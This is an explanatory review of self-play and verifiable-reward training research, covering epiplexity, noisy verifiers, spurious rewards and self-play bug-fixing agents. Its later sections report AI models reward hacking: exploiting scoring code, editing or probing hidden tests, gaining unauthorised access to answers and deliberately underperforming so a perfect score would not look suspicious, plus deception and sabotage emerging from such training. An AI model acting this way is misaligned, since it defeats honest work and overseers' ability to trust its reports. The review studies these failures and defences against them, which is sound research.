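In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose a common explanation for these stalls. They argue that a loop stops improving once the new tasks it produces contain no more structure for the model to learn, regardless of how its rewards change.

To make "structure" measurable they use epiplexity, a quantity that Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. Consider all the models P that fit within a given number of parameters and a given amount of computation, and pick the one that minimises

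|P| + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

Here |P| is the length in bits of the model's description, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data X using the model's predictions. A longer model reduces the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description. The epiplexity of the data is |P| for the model with the smallest total.

A million copies of one letter have low epiplexity, because a tiny model predicts them perfectly. Random digits also have low epiplexity, because no model helps predict them and so the shortest model is best. A large collection of working programs has high epiplexity, because a model that has learned a lot about programming can predict it better. Epiplexity also depends on the learner. Well-encrypted text has a pattern, but it looks random to any learner without the key.

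Nobody can search through all possible models, so Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. For each token, they subtract the model's loss after training from its loss when the token first appeared in training, then add up the differences. A token with a loss of 6 bits at first and 1 bit after training contributes 5 bits. A random digit has a loss of 3.3 bits both times and contributes nothing, unless the model has memorised it.

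### Two small experiments on Absolute Zero's puzzles

In one experiment, three proposer models wrote puzzles of Absolute Zero's three types, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. Epiplexity was higher in puzzles from stronger proposers, and far higher in program puzzles than in the other two types. As the learner grew, measured epiplexity first rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data instead of finding its patterns. They add that a stronger proposer alone may also reduce the information in the data, though the fall in this experiment came from a larger learner.

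In the other experiment, they trained a 3B model with Absolute Zero's published code and measured the epiplexity, in thousands of bits, of the puzzles it wrote over nine iterations.

| Puzzle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the program | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Find the input | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
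| Find the output | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

The solver's reward rose over the same period on all three types, most on input puzzles, where it went from 0.15 to 0.94. The proposer's reward on those puzzles fell from −0.15 to −0.46, as expected if they had become too easy. So a rising solver reward does not mean that the tasks are getting richer.

The table is weaker support for the larger claim, because epiplexity jumped between a low and a high level instead of declining steadily, and two of the three rows end above where they began. A sixfold change from one iteration to the next, followed by a return to almost exactly the old value, looks more like an unstable measurement than a change in what the proposer writes. This is possibly because the estimate uses whichever pass through the data minimises the total description length, so a small shift in which pass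 is selected could change the result a lot. Liu and colleagues say that the solver's ability declined and the tasks collapsed into a few patterns, but they give no test scores to compare with the table.

An experiment could show that a shortage of learnable information causes stalls only if epiplexity, the measure of that information, fell before test scores leveled off in repeated runs, and raising it restarted progress. Liu and colleagues call their own experiments diagnostic and concede that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that learnable structure need not be useful. If R-Zero's answer key is systematically wrong, for example, it has structure a model can learn, and learning it makes the model worse.

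### Outside documents and hints

Liu and colleagues recommend that a loop bring in outside information, let the model's capacity grow, and keep the proposer and verifier improving along with the solver. Their experiments don't test these recommendations as remedies.

SPICE (Self-Play In Corpus Environments), a 2025 system, already uses outside information by basing its tasks on documents. The proposer sees a passage that the solver doesn't, and the passage can supply an answer that doesn't depend on the solver's vote. SPICE's developers report improved reasoning, and Liu and colleagues cite the system in support of their recommendation. But they object that the collection of documents is fixed, so sampling from it comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the collection, and the proposer may not keep up with the solver. They suggest that the proposer look for documents that match the solver's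 current failures.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, take the opposite course and remove even the vote, so that the loop can train on open-ended requests that have no single right answer. A proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward is based on

δ = average over tokens of [ log p(token | question) − log p(token | question, hint) ]

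where the tokens are those of the answer written without the hint. If the hint makes a typical token of that answer half as likely, δ is 0.69. A hint that tells the generator nothing new leaves δ near zero. Penalties for long hints and repeated questions are subtracted, and the generator then trains to prefer its hinted answers to its unhinted ones.

The reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME, which is about one and a half of its 30 problems. These gains came within several rounds, and R-Zero's 4B model also improved for three rounds before it declined.

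δ measures only how much a hint changes the answer, and a false hint can change it as much as a true one. The system discards the half of the pairs with the largest δ, but wrong changes with a smaller δ remain. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a simplified version, but it depends on how rarely a hinted answer is worse than the unhinted one, and nothing outside the model checks that. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge that trains alongside the other two roles, using predefined preference pairs.

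### Pretraining on random programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest of these attempts, because it also drops the pretrained model. It starts with two networks, a generator and a learner, whose parameters are random. The generator writes programs in a tiny language of eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, in which every possible string runs without an error. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from those before it. The labels are always right because they come from running the program. Running it doesn't show whether the sequence is worth learning, so the generator's reward has to measure that.

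Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that are hard to predict, as theorem-writing loops reward theorems that are hard to prove. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by inserting random bytes. They settled on a reward that compares the change a sequence would cause in the learner with the changes the learner has recently made:

reward = | Σ gⱼ · sⱼ · dⱼ |

The sum runs over the learner's parameters. For parameter j, gⱼ is the slope of the learner's loss on the new sequence, dⱼ is how far the parameter has moved since the halfway point of training so far, and sⱼ is a scale taken from the optimizer. A sequence the learner has mastered gives slopes near zero. Random bytes give nonzero slopes, but these shouldn't line up with the direction the learner has been moving. This reward was chosen in a small-scale search over several candidates, so the explanation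 came at least partly after the choice.

The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech, music and DNA improved as self-play continued, following a smooth power law in computation. It improved much more slowly on programs drawn at random from the same language. The generator had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while Cowsik and colleagues found no such program among 164 million random ones.

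They also tested whether the generator's later programs were better training data. They built fixed collections of about 4 million programs from versions of the generator up to a given point in training, and trained a fresh one-million-parameter model on each. Collections that included programs from later in training had higher epiplexity, and the models trained on them predicted natural data better. This pattern, which Liu and colleagues looked for in Absolute Zero and didn't find, supports the idea that a loop can keep adding learnable structure, though the correlation between epiplexity and prediction doesn't establish that one causes the other.

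Artificial data from self-play prepared a model better for images, music and speech than sequences from hand-designed grammars did, but worse for text and code. Using self-play as a first stage before ordinary training reduced the natural data a 24-million-parameter model needed to converge, from 496 million tokens to 320 million on audio and from 588 million to 421 million on images. Most of the difference in accuracy had disappeared by convergence, and the comparison excludes the computation spent on self-play.

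Self-play can't teach such a learner facts about the world, such as the capital of France, because a programming language doesn't contain them. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and present the method as a supplement to natural data. They used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, but not to train the models. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the 3B model that levelled off in Absolute Zero.

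## Verifiers that make random errors

Python interpreters and proof assistants almost never grade an output wrongly, but many other verifiers regularly do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of the correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

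To measure how errors affect training, researchers take an accurate verifier and flip some of its grades. They still have the true grades, so they can choose the error rate and measure the model's real accuracy. Most add random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, which leaves the model no pattern to exploit.

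### How many accepted outputs are correct

Let p be the model's success rate, t the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. Therefore

correct share of accepted outputs = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct output and 2% of the wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, then out of 10,000 outputs the verifier accepts 5,000 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted outputs are correct. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 100 correct outputs and 198 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted outputs are correct.

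| Success rate | Correct share, no false rejections | Correct share, half of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 74% |
| 1% | 34% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

False acceptances do the most harm on the hardest tasks, where the model produces few correct outputs to outnumber them. The verifier's precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and precision measured on easy tasks is a poor estimate of precision on hard ones.

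GRPO has the same problem. With a 1% success rate and eight samples, a group has an 8% chance of containing a correct output and a 15% chance of containing a wrongly accepted one. If the verifier accepts only the wrong output, that output gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, studied a method designed to amplify rare successes. Noisy rewards sharply lowered pass@1 on arithmetic puzzles, but lowered pass@k at large k much less.

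Still, 34% is a great improvement on 1%. Dividing the correct accepted outputs by the wrong ones gives

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t / f

In the example, t/f is 50. If expert iteration made the model reproduce the accepted outputs exactly, and the verifier made new random errors each round, the model's share of correct outputs would rise from 1% to 34% after one round and 96% after two. The odds of a correct output improve whenever t is greater than f.

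### A model with two outcomes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same condition for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, an output is either good or bad. A good output has an expected reward of t and a bad one f. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation σ, so their expected advantages differ by (t − f)/σ. For small updates with learning rate η, the success rate then changes at the rate

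η · (t − f)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of outputs accepted. Every factor except t − f is positive, so the success rate rises towards 100% if the verifier accepts good outputs more often than bad ones (t > f). If the two rates are equal, the success rate does not change on average, and if bad outputs pass more often, it falls towards zero. Random noise that leaves t above f slows learning without reversing it.

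How much it slows learning depends on the task. The formula gives these speeds relative to a perfect verifier:

| Verifier's errors | Speed at 50% success | Speed at 1% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% false acceptances | 98% | 57% |
| 50% false rejections | 58% | 71% |
| 20% of each | 60% | 15% |

On the hard task, accepting one in fifty wrong outputs does more damage than rejecting half the correct ones. False rejections matter more near the end of training, when they make the remaining failure rate fall in inverse proportion to training time rather than to its square.

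These results assume that errors are random and independent, groups are large, updates are small, and tasks don't affect one another. The model must also succeed sometimes, because nothing changes at p = 0. The results also assume no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward's push balances the pull back towards the reference. A noisier verifier weakens the reward's push, so training settles at a lower success rate however long it runs.

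### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems without a drift penalty and flipped the grades of individual outputs at random. The base model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result below is the average of five runs.

| False acceptances | False rejections | t − f | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
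| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value, and Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong responses, which automatically scored zero, may have contributed. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually catch up.

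Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of decimal numbers, using verifiers with false-acceptance or false-rejection rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy, though Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo finished lower with 50% false rejections.

### Which error costs more

At the same t − f, Rad and colleagues found false acceptances more harmful than false rejections, with accuracies of 14.6% and 16.0% respectively. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, after training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's word problems with error rates of up to 50% of each kind.

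The two-outcome formula may reconcile these results. If a verifier makes only one kind of error and t − f is the same, false acceptances slow learning more when the success rate is below 50%, and false rejections slow it more above 50%. Rad's model started at 12.8%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted curves to their results. With a perfect verifier and eight samples per problem, these curves give a final accuracy of about 61% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 40% for their 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, the fitted accuracy is less than a percentage point lower with 30% false rejections than with 30% false acceptances. For the smaller model, it is four points lower with false acceptances, contrary to their general conclusion.

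This is tentative because they ran each setting only once. The larger model's fitted curve even predicts better results with a moderately noisy verifier than with a perfect one, which is more likely a flaw in the fit than a benefit of noise.

### Flipping one grade or a whole group

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a striking case of tolerance to random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training failed when they reversed 50%. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

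The rise from 5% overstates how much the model learned from correct grades. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as responses grew too long to finish. Training with accurate grades beat that peak by 5.6 points and training with noisy grades beat it by 1.8, so the noise may have removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

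Lv and colleagues flipped all the outputs for a question together because they expected flips of single outputs to have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the reverse on programming tasks. Their reward is mainly the share of unit tests a program passes. The table gives the final validation score, out of 100, when 10% of the chosen units were flipped.

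| Unit flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results across a group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one output | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test result for one output | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens 10% of the time, 90% of the updates move the model in the right direction and 10% move it equally far in the wrong one, leaving 80% of the clean signal on average. A group whose grades are all the same still provides no training signal after they are all flipped. Flipping grades independently, though, can create differences within such a group. If all eight outputs are wrong, a 10% flip rate makes at least one look right 57% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces a wrong output chosen by chance. These errors cancel out on average, but they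 make each update less reliable.

Several rows in the table come from only one or two runs. Whole-group flips were tested in more runs, and there Qwen3's average late score stayed within a point of the clean result up to 20% noise and fell by two points at 30%. The uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Despite the paper's title, Plesner and colleagues decline to name a generally safe error rate.

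### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key stays the same from one attempt to the next, so more sampling can't average it out. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with keys in which some answers were the model's own earlier mistakes. On those questions, the verifier always rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one that the model already tends to give, so t − f is negative.

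Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the answer key was wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of it was wrong. Training on the fully wrong key worked about as well as rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. The model trained on that key also scored below the base model at pass@k for every k above 1. A key of random whole numbers was even worse, reducing accuracy to below the base model's.

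Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Correcting them raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

Knowing the error rate doesn't solve this problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often the verifier makes each kind of error and adjusts the update to undo the shrinkage by the factor t − f, gaining up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on their wrong keys and gave it the true noise rate. But an average rate can't identify which questions have the wrong answer, and accuracy didn't recover.

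### Buying back the loss with computation

If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, but noisy runs still trailed clean ones. By their fitted curve, the extra samples raised the larger model's accuracy by about 7 points. In another test, with equal rates of both kinds of error, the larger model did better with 30% noise and 64 samples than with a perfect verifier and 4 samples. Taking 16 times as many samples can therefore outweigh a lot of noise, but a better verifier would usually improve results further at the same number of samples.

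They used a drift penalty and made one pass through the data, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a lasting gap. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments behind *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which also had a drift penalty and a fixed amount of training. Those runs didn't clip updates either. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with noise by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training method.

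### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards make t equal f, so the two-outcome model predicts no average improvement.

The effect mostly failed to transfer. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under such rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and again found a clear gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but no lasting gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

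Shao and colleagues also reported gains from training on wrong answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers and removed 16.4% of them because they were actually correct. This weakens the evidence that training on wrong answers helps, but it can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't use an answer key.

### Contamination, prompts and clipping

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word.

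They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. The first test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the benchmark. The second is less decisive about why random rewards helped on the benchmark, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and proposes that training with random rewards makes it retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

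Some of the gain does not depend on the model having memorized the answers. Qwen's base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that the apparent improvement largely brought the model up to what it could already do without that format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that small prompt changes can substantially shift Qwen-Math's starting score.

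Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping favors habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Suppose a clipping rule stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 90% never does, since its limit would be 108%. Random rewards could then favor common behavior, which helps only if that behavior tends to produce right answers. Gupta and Joshi, however, cite work that finds the clipping effect too small to carry a useful signal and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. That work attributes gains from random rewards to the strength of the base model instead.

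*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies random rewards to successive versions of a model, and its results support a role for earlier training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Some random-reward runs reached high accuracy, but only with versions from a further stage, called mid-training. Other runs at that stage did not, which suggests an element of luck. The two-outcome model allows for this, since individual runs can still change when the average push is zero.

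The dispute also weakens the evidence that RLVR tolerates noise. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues measured their 72% on MATH-500, but Wu and colleagues found that the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete 21% of that benchmark's problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem. Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums are a better test because a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they cover only one simple skill.

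## Coding agents checked by unit tests

A unit test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Suites of such tests are the usual verifier for coding agents, language models that can open files, run commands and edit software over many steps. The tests' errors are usually repeatable, unlike the random errors that researchers add in noise experiments. A wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time, so a model can learn to write it.

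### From a repository to a reward

Most training tasks for coding agents come from the history of real software. A project keeps its code in a repository, which records every past change. When users find a fault, they describe it in an issue, written in ordinary prose. A developer fixes the fault and often adds tests for it. A training program can turn this record into a graded task:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and places it in a container, a sealed environment that also holds the other software the project needs.
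2. The agent reads the issue, explores the code and edits it.
3. The program runs two groups of tests on the edited code. One group failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, which shows whether the fault is gone. The other passed both times, which shows whether the agent has broken anything else.
4. The agent earns the full reward if every test passes.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both use this design. The first has 500 tasks that people have checked, and the public part of the second has 731 harder ones. A person has to write each issue and the tests to match it.

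### A model that plants its own bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that does not use issues. The loop starts with only containers that hold repositories, and one model both proposes and solves the tasks.

The proposer works out how to run the project's tests, then damages the code and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The reverse of the test changes serves as the task description. For example, the proposer might remove the code that reads dates, along with a test that checks one particular date. The solver would receive the damaged repository and the removed test, with no explanation in prose, and would have to make the test pass.

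A program checks each bug before the solver sees it. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number of them must fail once the bug is in place. The program also restores the damaged files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This shows that every damaged file contributes to the bug, but not that every change within a file affects a test result.

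If s is the share of solver attempts that repair the bug, the proposer's reward for a valid bug is

reward = 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if s is 0 or 1

An invalid bug earns −1. With eight attempts, the formula gives:

| Successful repairs | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | −0.80 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.78 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.10 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.80 |

As under Absolute Zero's similar rule, the proposer does best with bugs that are hard but not too hard, here those that the solver has about a 20% chance of fixing. The solver's reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

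Failed repairs also become tasks. The solver gets the code as an earlier attempt left it, with the original bug and whatever the attempt added. Wei and colleagues call the results higher-order bugs and argue that they resemble developers' accidental mistakes more closely than deleted code does. They stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

### Gains over human-written issues

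Training started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet gone through its own reinforcement learning. It lasted 150 steps on 512 GPUs, 448 of which only generated attempts. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 52 and 57 more tasks solved. Both benchmarks use prose descriptions of faults, which the self-play tasks never included, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request.

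Those gains are relative to the starting model. Wei and colleagues also trained a baseline on the same containers with human-written issues and tests, and the self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around two points, so a lead at any one step would be weak evidence. A lead on both benchmarks throughout the run is better evidence, but 150 steps are too few to show which method would level off first.

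Training only the proposer made the model worse at the benchmarks. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play, worked less well than training both. The solver learned least when the proposer's prompt simply asked for bugs, which led the model to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a starting value from 0 to 1. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and a mixture of deletions and reversals of old changes worked best.

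The difficulty reward, however, made little difference. A proposer rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well, much as Absolute Zero did only slightly worse when its proposer wasn't trained. Wei and colleagues suspect that the proposer can't learn what made a bug hard from a single noisy success rate.

### How a proposer could stop the learning

A bug proposer has easier ways to earn its reward than a Go player, which can win only by playing better than its opponent. Wei and colleagues describe some that would stop the solver from improving. The proposer could plant a fault that appears at random and hide it in code too tangled for the solver to understand. The solver would then succeed at exactly the rate that earns the proposer the most reward, and practice wouldn't help. Requiring repeatable tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because a fault can depend on the exact text of the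 solver's code and so look random from one attempt to the next.

A proposer could also adjust difficulty in only one way. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can add digits until the success rate is right and never pose any other kind of problem. In software, it could keep posing one type of bug and hide it under more layers of confusing code.

These strategies are theoretical, and a proposer that knows little about its own situation may never find them. Still, because of them, Wei and colleagues recommend less self-play than would be justified for a board game. They want the tasks to stay close to a large and varied set of real repositories, and the proposer to stay close to its original instructions. They don't expect an agent to get better at communicating with people unless training keeps using human language. The model also practises hiding bugs from tests,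 a skill they acknowledge someone could misuse.

### Wrong programs that pass

The checks on a planted bug show that the tests detect that bug, but not that they reject every bad repair. Suppose a function should return the middle value of a list, and the tests use only lists of three and five numbers. A program that crashes on lists of even length will pass, and so will one that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers.

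Formal verification would catch both programs, but it requires a formal specification, which ordinary repositories rarely have. Tests can also reject correct code, for instance when they require an exact error message that wasn't in the issue.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the grading, because it works in the environment where the tests run. It might edit the test files or find a copy of the answer. Self-play SWE-RL prevents both by restoring the original test files before grading and by deleting the repository's history, where the solver could look up the undamaged code. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how much difference these precautions made.

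### One round on a hard task

If 0.01% of a model's outputs solve a task and another 0.1% pass the tests without solving it, a million outputs will include 100 correct solutions and 1,000 false ones that all pass. Expert iteration then trains the model on every output that passed, and about 91% of those are false solutions.

A verifier that accepted every correct output and a random 0.1% of the wrong ones could do equally badly in the first round. The two verifiers' results differ from the second round on, as we can calculate by assuming that the model exactly reproduces the mixture it last trained on.

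| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors: outputs that are correct | 0.01% | 9.1% | 99% |
| Gap in the tests: outputs that are correct | 0.01% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Gap in the tests: outputs that pass | 0.11% | 100% | 100% |

When wrong outputs that passed once are graded again, the verifier with random errors rejects nearly all of them, because they had passed only by luck, but the unit tests accept the same false solutions again. The training score reaches 100% while the true success rate stays at 9%. Further training on these grades will not help the model separate correct solutions from false ones, because the tests grade both as correct.

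GRPO doesn't distinguish between them either. A real repair tends to be specific to one bug, whereas a shortcut may work on many tasks and be reinforced on each. The false share could then grow beyond 91%.

A long training run can reward even a rare shortcut many times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 5.3 million graded outputs. In a run of that size, a shortcut that appears once in 100,000 outputs would appear about 53 times, and the tests would reward it each time.

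Based on the same numbers, a stronger test suite would have to reject 90% of the false solutions, while still accepting the real ones, for half of the accepted outputs to be correct. Raising that share to 91% would require rejecting 99% of the false solutions.

### Reward hacking by recent models

Reward hacking is common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that earned impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. METR found that, when asked, the models disavowed such strategies and identified them as something users wouldn't want, so the cause was not a misunderstanding of the task.

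Asking a model for honest work may not reduce reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a test in which the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time, compared with 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be chance if the sample was small, but there is no sign that the request worked.

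*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent cases, drawn from evaluations and from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes how the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that flags only implausibly good results would have missed this cheating.

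Models don't always write such reasoning down. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, so some of its reward had depended on that representation. This alone doesn't prove that the model was cheating.

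### Hidden tests

One defence is to hide some tests from the agent. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail on new inputs, as it would in Strozzi's experiment with hidden examples.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compared three ways to detect cheating: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that judges whether the agent cheated. It also compared them with human review. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while the language model was highly effective in clear cases. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, engaged in explicit reward hacking on the benchmark.

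This result concerns detection and doesn't show what would happen if a loop used hidden tests as its reward from the start. Hidden tests might still prevent a model from learning to store answers, because stored answers would no longer earn reward. But they catch only the faults they cover. A solution may also pass them by misusing the environment, for instance by finding the correct answer instead of working it out.

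Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden test suite. An agent that can submit repeatedly and see the results may be able to learn about the tests even if it can't open the files. Adding a language model as a judge would close some of these gaps, but training on the judge's verdicts would reward the agent for fooling the judge as well.

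### Effects outside programming

Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models more likely to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Under some conditions, the misbehavior included deception and sabotage. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

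Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training prompt states that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, so exploiting it no longer defies instructions and should be less likely to make the model defiant in general. Højmark and colleagues report that this reduces the wider effects but can still have undesirable ones. It also doesn't stop the loop from reinforcing the false solutions.

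### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

When a grader rewards the behavior that developers intend, a model that tries to follow their intent acts the same as one that tries to score well with the grader. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes that good behavior will score highly.

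Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. Telling it in the prompt would be unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and respond to what it thinks the testers want. They use fine-tuning instead:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The grader might reward double quotation marks, for instance, while users want single ones.
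2. One copy of the tested model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and a program records the style they use.

The measure is

grader gap = rate of style f when the grader wants f − rate of style f when the other party wants f

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents have to say that the grader and someone else prefer different styles. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably agreed, so a change of style didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

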